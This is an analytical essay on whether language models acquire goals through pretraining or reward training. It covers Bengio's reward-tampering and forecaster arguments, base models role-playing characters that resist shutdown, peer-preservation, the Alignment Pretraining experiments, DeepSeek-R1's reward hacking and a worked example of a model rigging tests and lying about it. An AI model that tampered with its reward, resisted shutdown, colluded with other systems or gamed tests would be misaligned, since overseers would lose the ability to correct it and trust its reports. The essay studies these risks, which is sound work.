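The most extreme case is reward tampering, where a system takes control of the reward itself. Bengio and his co-authors imagine a bear cub that learns tricks in return for fish. Once it has grown into a grizzly, it can take the fish without doing the tricks. An AI system's reward is a number in a computer's memory, and a system that could overwrite it would get the maximum at every step, even when it couldn't do what people asked. It would also have reasons to hide its plan until nobody could stop it,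 and to prevent a later shutdown. The researchers cite a proof that, under mild assumptions, tampering is the best policy for an agent that maximises long-term reward.

That proof concerns an ideal maximiser. Real training only makes rewarded outputs more likely, and it can produce a network that has useful habits but does not pursue reward. Bengio and colleagues accept that a simple agent may only associate reward with doing what people ask, and that it would need a good understanding of computers and machine learning to tamper with its reward in ways it had never tried in training. Their argument therefore implies a danger that grows with ability, but it is weak evidence about any particular model today.

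### A forecaster that can cause a bank run

Reward can create goals even in a system whose only job is to make accurate predictions. Suppose depositors trust a forecaster and ask it how likely a run on their bank is. If it publishes 95%, enough of them withdraw their money to make a run 95% likely. If it publishes 40%, a run is 40% likely. Both forecasts are accurate, since each matches the chance of a run after depositors read it.

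They don't earn the same score, though. When an accurate forecaster publishes the probability $p$, its expected log loss is

$$-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

The expected log loss is about 0.20 for the forecast of 95% and about 0.67 for the forecast of 40%, because a nearly certain run is easier to predict than an uncertain one. If developers reward the forecaster for the score it actually gets, and it tries both forecasts, training will push it towards 95% and so towards causing the run.

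The reward pushes the forecaster to make outcomes more predictable, which isn't always harmful. If publishing a 2% chance of a bank run would make a run 2% likely, the expected loss would be only about 0.10, so the same reward would push the forecaster to calm the depositors.

It can also push the forecaster away from accuracy. Let $p(q)$ be the chance of a run after the forecaster publishes $q$. The slope of its expected loss is

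$$L'(q)=\frac{q-p(q)}{q(1-q)}+p'(q)\log\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

The first term corrects inaccurate forecasts and is zero when $q=p(q)$. The second term arises only because publishing a forecast changes what happens. If a slightly higher forecast would make a run slightly more likely, this term is negative at an accurate forecast of 95%, and the forecaster can reduce its loss by exaggerating the risk. At an accurate forecast of 40%, the term is positive, and the forecaster can do so by understating the risk. So a reward for accuracy doesn't reliably produce honest forecasts when people act on them.

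If developers fit the forecaster only to records of past bank runs, its answers in training can't change whether those runs happened. The term with $p'(q)$ disappears, leaving only the correction for inaccuracy. The consequences of answering 95% rather than 40% therefore have no influence on training.

This removes the predictor's incentive to cause a run but not its ability to cause one. A published forecast of 95% leads depositors to empty the bank, whatever the reason for publishing it. There are still two accurate answers to choose between, and Bengio and colleagues would leave that choice to the software around the predictor, which would apply explicit criteria that people can audit.

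Bengio made the long-term version of this argument to 80,000 Hours. He said earlier safety researchers assumed that training an "oracle", a system that only answers questions, meant rewarding it for good predictions. An oracle that maximised its accuracy over the whole future could lie today so that people would give it more computing power, or lead them to kill one another because an empty world is easier to predict. He contrasted such an oracle with a climate model, whose answers don't depend on whether people will do something stupid with them.

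### Any architecture will do

About three years before that interview, Bengio showed a meeting of reinforcement learning researchers a slide that contained only the words "Reinforcement learning is evil". His actual position is less blunt. He told 80,000 Hours that he objects to optimising a system for future events in the world, including the accuracy of its own future predictions.

Developers can do that without reinforcement learning. They could fit ten forecasters to past data, deploy them all, and keep the one with the best record. A forecaster that happened to cause bank runs would have a good chance of being kept. Bengio and colleagues therefore also forbid choosing between versions of their predictor based on errors measured after deployment.

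The objection does not apply to every method that uses a reward. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed training parts of their system as generative flow networks, which learn to produce each possible output with a probability proportional to its reward. The reward for a scientific theory would be higher if the theory was simple and explained a fixed set of data. The optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has much the same form. The danger of reward training therefore depends on what the reward measures and whether the system's outputs can change the thing being measured, not on the form of the optimum.

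Bengio's arguments don't refer to tokens, transformers or writing from left to right, and the agent that ran past the coin was playing a video game. He told 80,000 Hours that his proposal, the Scientist AI, would use large neural networks of whatever type works best, and that the method "doesn't care about what is the architecture". He also said its training is much closer to pretraining than to reinforcement learning, which he counted as an advantage because pretraining works so well.

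Bengio does not object to calculating next-token probabilities either, since he and his colleagues explain how to get them from their own predictor. The predictor gives the probability that a statement is true. For the opening "The cat", one would define a statement for each possible next token, such as "the text continues in one of the ways that begin with 'sat'". In principle, the probabilities of these statements are the probabilities that a language model would give to the tokens, but Bengio and colleagues have not yet tested whether this works with a real predictor.

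### Does a pretrained model have goals?

Pretraining fits a model to text that already exists, so by the reasoning of the bank example it gives the model no incentive to change the world. Bengio and colleagues drew the same conclusion in 2025, writing that a language model trained on the distribution of human text "is not goal-directed", and that developers usually add goals afterwards, by fine-tuning it to follow instructions and by reinforcement learning. They explained why the Scientist AI would have no goals by comparing it to a pretrained language model. Yet Bengio told 80,000 Hours that pretraining and reinforcement learning both "induce implicit goals", and the 2026 paper takes the same position.

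The 2025 paper contains both views, so they can't be explained by Bengio changing his mind between papers. It has a long section on the dangers of imitation, and in a later passage Bengio and colleagues prefer to train their system from scratch because a pretrained model could "implicitly embody human-like agency".

One possibility is to distinguish the model from the characters it writes. A base model assigns probabilities to what a landlord, a tenant or a judge would write, and it has no preference about which of them gets their way. Each text it generates may still pursue one character's aims. This distinction fits the 2025 paper's claim that when software puts a goal into an untuned model's prompt, the output is a sample of what a person with that goal would have written. It also fits the paper's claim that goal-directedness needs a persistent state to keep track of the goal. A base model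 keeps no memory between prompts, but when software runs it as an agent and keeps adding to the same text, the text can carry a character's goal from one step to the next.

This makes the statements consistent, but it weakens the argument about removing one component of agency. If a model without goals can play a character that has them, then showing that the model isn't goal-directed doesn't show that the running system is safe. One has to look for goals in the whole system, including its software and prompt. The distinction between model and character also matters less when nearly all the characters share a drive. If most human personas would resist being switched off, a model with no preference among them would still usually play one that resists.

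One can also distinguish the training objective from what the model learns. Log loss on a fixed text doesn't favour any outcome in the world, which is why the 2025 paper groups language models with ordinary classifiers. But the network may learn goal-directed behaviour, because people with goals wrote the text. The 2026 paper defines implicit agency by behaviour, so such agency can arise from an objective that contains no preference.

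This also removes the contradiction and fits the later work better, since Bengio and colleagues ask for contextualized data as well as a neutral objective. But it weakens the comparison in the 2025 paper. If a pretrained language model can pick up human drives despite its neutral objective, then similar training is no evidence that the Scientist AI would be free of them. Much of the case for the Scientist AI must rest on its data, and on whether labelling people's words as claims leads a network to explain human goals without adopting them.

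### Whether imitation or reward is the greater worry

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, was surprised that Bengio gave pretraining so much weight. AI companies put enormous effort into turning models into proactive agents with explicit goals, and Wiblin thought things were most likely to go wrong in that process.

The 2026 paper gives some support to Wiblin's view. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm usually requires many outputs that work together, across many queries or users. A base model that plays a different character for each prompt has little to make its outputs work together. Reward training can strengthen the same behaviour across all prompts, so it seems the more likely source of a consistent goal.

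But Bengio and colleagues also describe reinforcement learning as amplifying a problem that begins in pretraining, and the formula for the best model under a KL penalty shows how that could happen. Suppose a base model resists shutdown in 1% of its outputs because some people in its training text would have done so. If resisting earns one more point of reward than complying, and $\beta=0.25$, the share rises to about 36%. It rises only because the reward happens to favour resisting, and it would have stayed at zero if the base probability had been zero.

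Bengio told Wiblin that he worries about both stages of training. As evidence that pretraining matters, he pointed to peer-preservation, where AI systems disobey instructions to protect other AI systems from shutdown. He finds this difficult to explain through reward hacking or instrumental goals, because it isn't clear what an AI system gains by protecting another one. But people often protect others like themselves.

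In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest an answer to that puzzle. The "self" in self-preservation could be a set of goals rather than one running copy of a program, so a system would have an instrumental reason to protect any other system that shared its goals. They also argue that AI systems would rationally collude whenever this helped each of them achieve its goals. Peer-preservation could therefore come from imitation, instrumental reasoning or both, and these are hard to tell apart in a model that has been through pretraining and reward training. It would be much better to look for peer-preservation in a model that has only been pretrained.

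## A pretrained model with no reinforcement learning

A base model is the best place to look for goals learned by imitation, because it has had no reward training that could have created them. The peer-preservation that Bengio cited to Wiblin is not conclusive evidence that models learn goals this way. The University of California researchers who studied it think models may have picked it up from human data (Fortune, 2026), but they tested finished products such as GPT-5.2, in which post-training could also be the cause.

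All of LeCun's arguments apply to a base model. If software only samples one token after another from it, the system is what he means by a pure LLM. It also hasn't had the reward training that was associated with steadier accuracy after mistakes in experiments by Sinha and colleagues.

Only part of Bengio's case applies to a pretrained model with no reinforcement learning (RL). The model has no reward to hack or tamper with, but his claim that a model which imitates people will also imitate their drives still applies. The web now holds a lot of writing by chatbots that went through RL, so a base model trained on recent text could still copy a habit that reward first produced in another model.

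### Working out who is writing

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) shows how a network can learn from text alone to tell what kind of author is writing. He imagines an encyclopedia with three kinds of author. Some believe one set of propositions, some believe another, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article is an unsigned list of ten propositions from a single author.

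Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 of these articles and then had it generate new ones. Of the new articles, 31% were consistent with the first kind of author, 33% with the second, and 36% only with the third, close to the equal shares in the training data. Partway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first kind of author, it produced that author's propositions 89% of the time.

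So the network had learned to infer an author and write accordingly, without explicit information that authors existed. This doesn't show that the network believes anything about the world its articles describe. It contradicts itself from one article to the next, and Andreas concludes that the network as a whole is clearly not an agent with something to communicate, though it can be made to act like one.

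As evidence about goals, Andreas cites results on a set of questions whose most common answers on the internet are false. Language models answered about 38% of them truthfully with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a "Professor Smith" who wanted to get them right, and less than 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts gave away the answers. The models still got 42% wrong with the Professor Smith prompt, and Andreas warns that such experiments show narrow parts of belief and desire that are useful for specific tasks.

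### A character's goals and the network's

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a base model, together with the software that samples from it, as a simulator that can play any number of characters. In their view, the simulator has no goals of its own, even when its characters do, and it doesn't play characters to serve a hidden plan.

They also don't think the model settles on one character in advance. They compare it to a player in a game of 20 questions who has to "think of" an object. A person would pick an object and stick to it, but the model only produces answers that fit its earlier ones. If the guesser gives up, asks for the object, and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that fits just as well. Likewise, at any point in a conversation, many characters could have produced the text so far, and each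 new sentence rules some of them out.

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a different point, that training on human text need not limit a model to human ability. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, he asks the reader to imagine predicting the next word of all the text on the internet. Some of that text probably lists products of two primes, each followed by the primes themselves. As in Cao and Vempala's example, predicting such a list is much harder than compiling it.

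If predicting people is a different task from being a person, that supports Bengio's doubt that imitation keeps a model at human level. But it also weakens his case, because a network could then predict a frightened person very well without anything in it that works like fear, just as a detective can work out which house a burglar will choose next without wanting to rob it.

Bengio accepts the detective's distinction, and his own proposal depends on it. He and his colleagues separate honestly predicting what agents will do from being an agent that makes predictions to influence events. He worries about the form of a base model's output. Asked about an embezzler who expects an audit, a forecaster would report a high chance that he deletes the accounts, whereas a base model continuing the embezzler's computer session would write the command that deletes them. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that one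 can only ask an ordinary language model how a person would respond. A prompt can change which person that is.

Shanahan and colleagues reach much the same practical conclusion, even though they deny that the simulator has goals. If a model can send email or use a bank account, its role-played actions have real effects, and they think an agent playing a character with a survival instinct could do at least as much harm as a real person under severe threat. The two sides therefore hardly differ on a single act, but they expect different patterns across thousands of acts. A network with its own goal would push them all toward that goal, while a simulator's acts would vary with the character each prompt called up.

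### One shutdown notice, two replies

Suppose a company uses a base model to write the replies of an AI scheduling assistant. The prompt ends with a notice that staff will switch the assistant off at six o'clock, followed by the start of its reply. If the notice comes after several pages of a dull maintenance log, the model writes that the assistant has saved the open bookings and passed the calendar to Maria. If the same notice comes after two chapters of a thriller, the model writes that the assistant has changed the passwords and locked the server room.

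A small calculation shows how one set of parameters can produce both. Let $c$ stand for the kind of character that the model infers. The chance of a resistant reply is

$$p(\text{resist}\mid\text{context})=\sum_c p(c\mid\text{context})\,p(\text{resist}\mid c).$$

Suppose there are only two kinds of character, a dutiful assistant that resists 1% of the time and a rogue that resists 80% of the time. If the log makes the rogue 2% likely, the chance of resistance is $0.02\times0.8+0.98\times0.01$, or about 2.6%. If the thriller makes the rogue 70% likely, the chance rises to about 56%. The increase comes entirely from the rogue being more likely, since each character resists at the same rate in both cases.

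Suppose the model happens to write a resistant reply after the maintenance log. That reply becomes part of the context, and by Bayes' rule the probability that the character is a rogue rises from 2% to 62%. The probability that its next reply is also resistant is then about 50%, up from 2.6%. The model has no more of a drive to survive than before, although the transcript would now read like that of an assistant determined to survive. A fresh copy given the original log would still comply about 97% of the time.

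Microsoft's Bing Chat may have shown a version of this in 2023, when it told a user that, if it had to choose, it would probably put its own survival before his. Shanahan and colleagues explain the remark as role-play, modelled on the many people in the training text who say "I" and don't want to die. But Bing Chat was a commercial product, so the remark doesn't show what pretraining alone would have produced.

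### What a persistent drive would look like

Any good predictor would expect the computer in the thriller to resist shutdown, so its resistance isn't evidence that the network has a drive of its own. Such a drive should also show up in stories where the character has no reason to keep running. A researcher could write prompts about an old caretaker robot that has asked to be retired, or a payroll program that only prints a monthly report, and check whether the continuations still tend to keep some computer running. The researcher would need to compare the result with how often such characters resist in real text the model hasn't seen, because that rate won't be zero.

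Pretraining works against a bias of this kind in situations that the training text covers. If assistants in maintenance logs resist 2.6% of the time and the model puts the chance at 10%, its average loss on that choice is about 0.04 higher than necessary, and further training will lower its estimate. Nothing corrects the model in situations unlike any in its training text, and a shutdown notice sent to a real AI system with access to real servers might well be one.

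It also matters whether the model behaves the same way with different audiences. Shanahan and colleagues describe a base model playing a crooked car dealer. One buyer knows only the car's mileage and another knows only its age, so the dealer has to tell them different lies. A tester who plays both buyers will catch him. One could similarly tell the model in one conversation that operators are watching and in another that they have gone home, and generate each reply many times, since a single alarming transcript could be an unlucky draw rather than evidence of a stable tendency.

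Shanahan and colleagues point out that a character based on a language model could try to preserve several different things, such as the servers it runs on, the process that serves all its users at once, or only the present conversation. Characters that disagreed about what to preserve would work against each other. If very different characters all tried to protect the same thing, such as the file that holds the model's parameters, that would be much better evidence that the network itself has a goal. It would also be more dangerous, because separate outputs would then work together.

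### Changing what a model reads about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct experiment on pretraining. It compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in what their training text contained about AI. The first learned from ordinary web text. The second learned from the same text with nearly everything about AI filtered out, which meant replacing about 9% of the documents. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus a large set of synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions. The AI systems behave badly in one model's synthetic documents and well in the other's.

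The model answered 4,174 test questions, choosing between two possible actions in each as an AI assistant. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the assistant's own values. The bad option always has some instrumental appeal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the questions drawn from articles, but the researchers wrote none for the questions drawn from textbooks.

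| Training text | Bad option chosen, article questions | Bad option chosen, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

These results come from base models, so reinforcement learning can't explain them. Training documents about AI affect what a model writes when it writes as an AI. Only the effect of the good examples carried over to situations that the added documents didn't cover.

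But a model that picked at random would score 50%. The ordinary model's 45% is barely better than that, and the 51% is about the same. These averages aren't evidence of a general drive for survival or power, though they could hide strong preferences that point in different directions on different questions. The filtered model's 31% might reflect human drives absorbed from the rest of the text, or the model might have guessed on 62% of the questions and chosen the good option on the others.

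The experiment also tests something slightly different from Bengio's claim. Tice and colleagues varied stories about AI, while Bengio worries about drives that appear in every kind of human writing. All four models were trained on plenty of that writing. To test his claim directly, researchers would have to vary how people in the training text react to threats, which is much harder to filter than mentions of AI. Other language models wrote the synthetic documents, so imitation can evidently give an AI character habits that no human had first.

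The results are more encouraging than one might expect from Bengio's account. If pretraining sets an AI character's default behaviour, changing the pretraining text can improve that behaviour, and adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones. Many of the good examples describe an AI system that considers the harmful option and rejects it. This fits Bengio's hope that how a text is presented matters as well as what it says, though his own remedy, contextualization, would label claims instead of adding examples of good behaviour.

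Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Their models were also too weak to carry out long tasks, and choosing between two options on a quiz is very different from taking an action such as locking a server room.

### What later training does to the habit

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training. They fine-tuned the models on 2.15 million example conversations, then trained them on pairs of better and worse answers, without rewarding them for text they generated. With a prompt that asked for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the bad option on 34% of the article questions. The model whose pretraining included text about well-behaved AI systems stayed at 9%. The effects of pretraining can therefore survive at least some later training.

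Tice and colleagues also found that the model trained on text about badly behaved AI was the worst of the four before post-training, but did better afterwards than the model trained on ordinary text. This result is harder to reconcile with the idea that post-training amplifies whatever the model learned in pretraining. They suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to remove from a model whose pretraining data contained a lot of it.

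Older evidence points the other way. Shanahan and colleagues cite 2022 experiments by Perez and colleagues in which some forms of RL from human feedback made language models more likely to express a desire for self-preservation. We would expect this if evaluators happened to reward answers that expressed that desire. But the models are now several generations old, and it is much easier for a model to say it would rather not be switched off than to prevent it. Tice and colleagues didn't use this kind of RL, so the two results don't contradict each other.

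### Where LeCun's critique comes in

LeCun's objections can't explain any of these differences. The four models that Tice and colleagues trained have the same network, write from left to right, learned from the same kind of loss, and do no search. All four have every feature he objects to in language models, yet their share of bad choices on the article questions ranges from 9% to 51%. Errors could hardly compound either, because each answer was a choice between two options.

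The formula $(1-e)^n$ predicts that a long text will go wrong somewhere. Both a dutiful assistant turning rogue halfway through a maintenance log and a rogue turning dutiful halfway through a thriller would be examples, and the formula gives no reason to think the first is more likely. Bachmann and Nagarajan's models failed to plan in a path-finding puzzle, as LeCun would expect, but their training data consisted of numbered points and connections, with no human drives to imitate.

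The two critiques overlap on one point, how well a character can pursue its goals. Andreas notes that standard planning algorithms branch and search for as long as they need to, which a network with a fixed number of layers can't do in general. He suggests energy-based models as one possible remedy, which LeCun might also suggest. Such a remedy would make the computer in the thriller a better planner, but there is no reason to think the model would write it into the story less often.

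## DeepSeek-R1: a language model trained by reinforcement learning

Tice and colleagues never rewarded their models for text the models had written. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, turned a base model into DeepSeek-R1-Zero almost entirely with such rewards. It gave the model questions with checkable answers and rewarded it for getting them right. In January 2025 the company released R1-Zero and a more polished version, DeepSeek-R1, and published how it trained both. OpenAI had released a similar model, o1, four months earlier but kept the details private.

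### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

The starting point, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), was DeepSeek-V3-Base, a transformer with 671 billion parameters, pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Developers usually fine-tune a base model on example answers before they start RL. The DeepSeek researchers skipped that stage because they suspected that human solutions would limit what the model tried. Each training step then goes as follows:

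1. The software picks 32 questions, such as a competition problem whose answer is a number, or a programming task that comes with tests. The researchers left out mathematical proofs, which are hard to check automatically.
2. The model writes 16 answers to each question. The prompt tells it to reason before giving its answer, but not how to reason.
3. A program checks each final answer. A correct answer earns a reward, and so does putting the reasoning and the answer between the required markers.
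4. The training algorithm compares the 16 answers to each question and makes the better ones more likely.

The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect, and favours answers that beat the estimate. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. If the answers to one question earn rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the "advantage" of answer $i$ is

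$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest.

Suppose that all 16 answers follow the format and four are correct. The mean reward for correctness is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces a correct answer more strongly when correct answers are rare. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

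Training assigns a single advantage to the whole answer, so if the answer ends correctly, a false start is reinforced as much as the line that corrects it. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun describes RL in games as a way of working out which moves deserve credit for a win, and he calls the version for language models a "similar but simpler process".

DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, producing about 5.3 million answers. On AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. As of late 2026, the strongest models have moved well beyond school competitions, and researchers test them on research-level mathematics.

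DeepSeek then built R1 because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable examples, ran RL, fine-tuned again on about 800,000 examples, and finished with more RL, partly using rewards from models that score helpfulness and safety. These steps raised the AIME score only to 79.8%. R1-Zero is better for studying the effects of reward, because R1's training combines reward with imitation of examples.

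### What changed in the answers

R1-Zero still generates one token at a time, as its base model does, but reinforcement learning made it more likely to generate outputs similar to those that ended in the right number during training.

The answers also became much longer, often reaching thousands of tokens. The researchers found that words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common during training. The model hardly used "wait" at first, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and far more after step 8,000. The researchers describe an "aha moment" in which the model stops partway through an equation and goes back over its steps.

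At step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum answer length, and they report that both length and accuracy jumped at that point. The higher limit may explain part of the late rise in "wait". A model can also write "wait" without correcting anything, so the accuracy figures are better evidence that the long answers help.

### A dilemma for LeCun

R1 poses a problem for LeCun's critique, though how serious a problem depends on what he is criticising. If his target is the autoregressive factorisation, the critique plainly covers R1. The programmer who blogs as antirez makes this point forcefully, writing that some people who had called LLMs a dead end began to say that o1 and R1 were "not just LLMs", although R1 uses the same next-token prediction they had criticised.

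R1's long answers count against the strong form of the argument from compounding errors, in which no error can be corrected. On a set of competition problems from 2024, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that doesn't reason in writing first, used an average of 711 tokens per problem, and R1 used roughly ten times as many. If each token had a 0.1% chance of ruining the answer for good, a 7,000-token answer would be correct less than 0.1% of the time. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems in one attempt. For 7,000-token answers, that score implies about one uncorrectable error per 30,000 tokens, even if such errors caused all its failures.

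The weaker form of the argument still holds, because R1 can get trapped in a wrong line of reasoning, as the researchers acknowledge. With 64 attempts at each AIME problem, it solves 90.0% of the problems at least once, so some of its failures depend on how a particular attempt went, and starting again can succeed where continuing would not have.

If LeCun's target is instead the pure LLM, R1 seems to be one by his own description, since he exempts only systems that choose among many candidates when someone asks a question. R1-Zero uses groups of 16 answers and a checker only during training. Afterwards, the model writes a single chain of reasoning with no outside search.

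The DeepSeek researchers tried adding search outside the model with Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind AlphaGo, which explores a branching set of possible moves and uses a second network to score them. They couldn't get it to keep improving the model, because text offers far more possible moves than chess and the scoring network was hard to train. LeCun could cite this in his favour, since he wants systems to search over abstract representations instead of tokens. But R1 succeeded without the component he says is missing.

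A defender of LeCun might reply that R1 searches inside its own text. It tries one approach, reaches a contradiction and tries another, which DeepSeek reasonably calls "in-context search". GPT-4o's results suggest that such revision can do something that repeated sampling can't. Taking the most common of 64 separate answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, because no answer could build on another. But GPT-4o differs from R1 in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of revision.

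But if a model that writes out a search is no longer a "pure LLM", then neither are most of the leading models now in use, because they also reason before answering. LeCun's complaint about missing search would then apply mainly to base models and older chatbots. The same network can also write either a direct answer or a long search, so "pure LLM" would describe how a model answers a question rather than how engineers built it.

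LeCun would do better to keep R1 within the scope of his critique and give up the strong form of the error-compounding argument. He would still have his arguments about video and about predicting the effects of actions, which competition mathematics doesn't test. He would also keep part of his argument about cost. He tells Manyika that getting experts to write answers for an ever larger range of questions becomes "ridiculously expensive". R1-Zero avoided most of that expense, but only where a program could check the result. For tasks such as writing, DeepSeek went back to human-written examples and a few hundred steps of RL.

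### Whether reward adds ability or selects it

The jump from 15.6% to 77.9% may reflect a new ability, or the base model may have already written correct solutions, but rarely, and reward made them common. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the second explanation in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

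The number of attempts allowed can change which model scores higher. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and that after RL it solves A in 90% and never solves B. With one attempt per problem, RL raises the average score from 6% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen and Llama models with up to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version with 128 attempts. In a separate training run, accuracy on the training questions rose from 26.1%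 to 42.5% with one attempt, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

They also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's answers. These answers were about as likely as the ones the base model most tended to write, which suggests that RL had not found answers that the base model was unlikely to give. They checked only two problems this way. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning, by contrast, improved results however many attempts the model was allowed.

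One objection is that a model given many attempts can get credit for lucky guesses. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. *Learning from Less* (2026) cites a reply by Wen and colleagues, who counted an answer only if its reasoning was also right and concluded that RL does extend genuine reasoning ability. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some of the reasoning. Of 25 hard school problems that the base model solved, 24 had at least one correct chain of reasoning, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. Their programming results are also hard to explain by guessing, because a program has to pass every test.

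Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why ordinary RL would not take a model beyond what its base model can already do. If a model solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains no correct answer 98% of the time. All the advantages are then zero, so the hardest problems contribute almost nothing to training. The obstacle is the lack of correct answers to learn from, not the KL penalty. DeepSeek set the penalty's coefficient to 0.001, and at that value the formula for the ideal model would multiply a correct answer's odds by $e^{1000}$.

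In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues therefore had a teacher supply worked reasoning for 20 problems near that edge, and then ran RL. With 256 attempts per problem, their method raised the share of problems solved by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RL lowered it by half a point. But this doesn't show that reward alone can extend a model's abilities, because the new ideas may have come from the teacher. *Guided-RLVR* (2026) also reports broader coverage, with a method that inserts steering tokens where the model's next-token predictions are uncertain. The paper still treats standard training as fundamentally limited to reinforcing existing reasoning.

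The evidence from R1 itself is mixed. DeepSeek got no meaningful gain from RL on two of its smaller models, which suggests that RL works only when the base model already has substantial ability. DeepSeek also says that the pretraining data contained many examples of reasoning, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. To rule out copying from earlier reasoning models, it used RL to train Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before any such model existed. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version Qwen2-Math-7B's makers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Nobody in these studies ran the many-attempts test on R1-Zero and its base model, so it is uncertain how far Yue's result applies to them.

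"Only selects" can also understate the effect of selection. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It completes the task once in ten billion attempts. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model completes the task 35% of the time. The base model could sometimes get each step right, but no realistic number of attempts would have produced a complete solution. Most of the tests above use single problems, so they provide little evidence about long tasks of this kind.

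The dispute matters less to Bengio's argument than it might seem. He worries about what a trained system will usually do, and a habit that training has made common is dangerous even if the base model already had it. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites controlled experiments by Zhao and colleagues in which RL tended to amplify behaviour already present in the pretraining data. If that holds for drives as well as for algebra, it supports Bengio's view that reward strengthens tendencies the model first learned by imitation.

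### What R1's rewards select for

R1 is an example of the reward route to agency that Bengio describes, but by his standards some of its rewards are less worrying than others. Training on mathematics problems rewards R1-Zero for writing correct text, not for affecting a person or the world. Nothing it writes can change the stored answer to a problem, just as no forecast can change the record of a past bank run.

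The last stage of R1's training comes closer to what Bengio fears. Bengio and colleagues object that RL from human feedback rewards outputs for their effects on the people who judge them. To reward helpfulness, DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by another language model. When the researchers kept training R1 on this reward, the reward continued to rise while the model's performance on programming competitions fell, which is reward hacking. They therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. They had already decided against using learned reward models for reasoning because they expected the same problem.

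This supports Bengio's claim that optimising a reward heavily makes it diverge from what its designers want. It is weak evidence of agency, though, because a model can drift towards whatever style a flawed judge overrates without planning to deceive the judge.

R1's human-sounding reasoning isn't good evidence of agency either. Rewarding correct answers produced a less personal voice in R1-Zero, which tends to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek chose the first-person style for its fine-tuning examples because users find it more engaging, and warns that the style may lead them to trust the model too much. A reader who senses a person behind R1's reasoning is therefore mostly noticing imitation of those examples.

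### How reward and imitation could interact

If a base model infers a character and writes as that character would, a reward could change which character it plays. Suppose that a model writes code as a careful programmer 95% of the time and as a cheat 5% of the time. When a task is too hard, the careful programmer rigs the tests in 2% of cases and the cheat does so in 60%. If only rigged answers earn reward on these tasks, the cheat's share of the rewarded answers is

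$$\frac{0.05\times0.6}{0.05\times0.6+0.95\times0.02}\approx 61\%.$$

Training on those answers could make the model act like a cheater more often, including in conversations unrelated to code. The reward would have reinforced only the rigging, so any other behavior that came with it, such as lying about the work afterwards, would come from what the model had learned from text about people who cheat.

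The description of the task should then matter as well. If the prompt says that the tests are an exercise and that the model should look for holes in them, a careful programmer might rig them as readily as a cheat would. The cheat's share of the rewarded answers would stay at 5%, and rewarding the rigging would teach the model much less about what sort of character to be.

This prediction follows from the account of characters, but a network could instead learn a narrow trick for passing tests that affects nothing else. If the prediction is right, bad behaviour should not be blamed on imitation or reward alone. Developers would have to fix the flawed tests and also consider what kind of person in the training text does the thing they are rewarding.

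As with the models that Tice and colleagues trained, LeCun's objections don't help here, because they apply equally whether or not the prompt calls the rigging an exercise.

### Models that keep working after a shutdown notice

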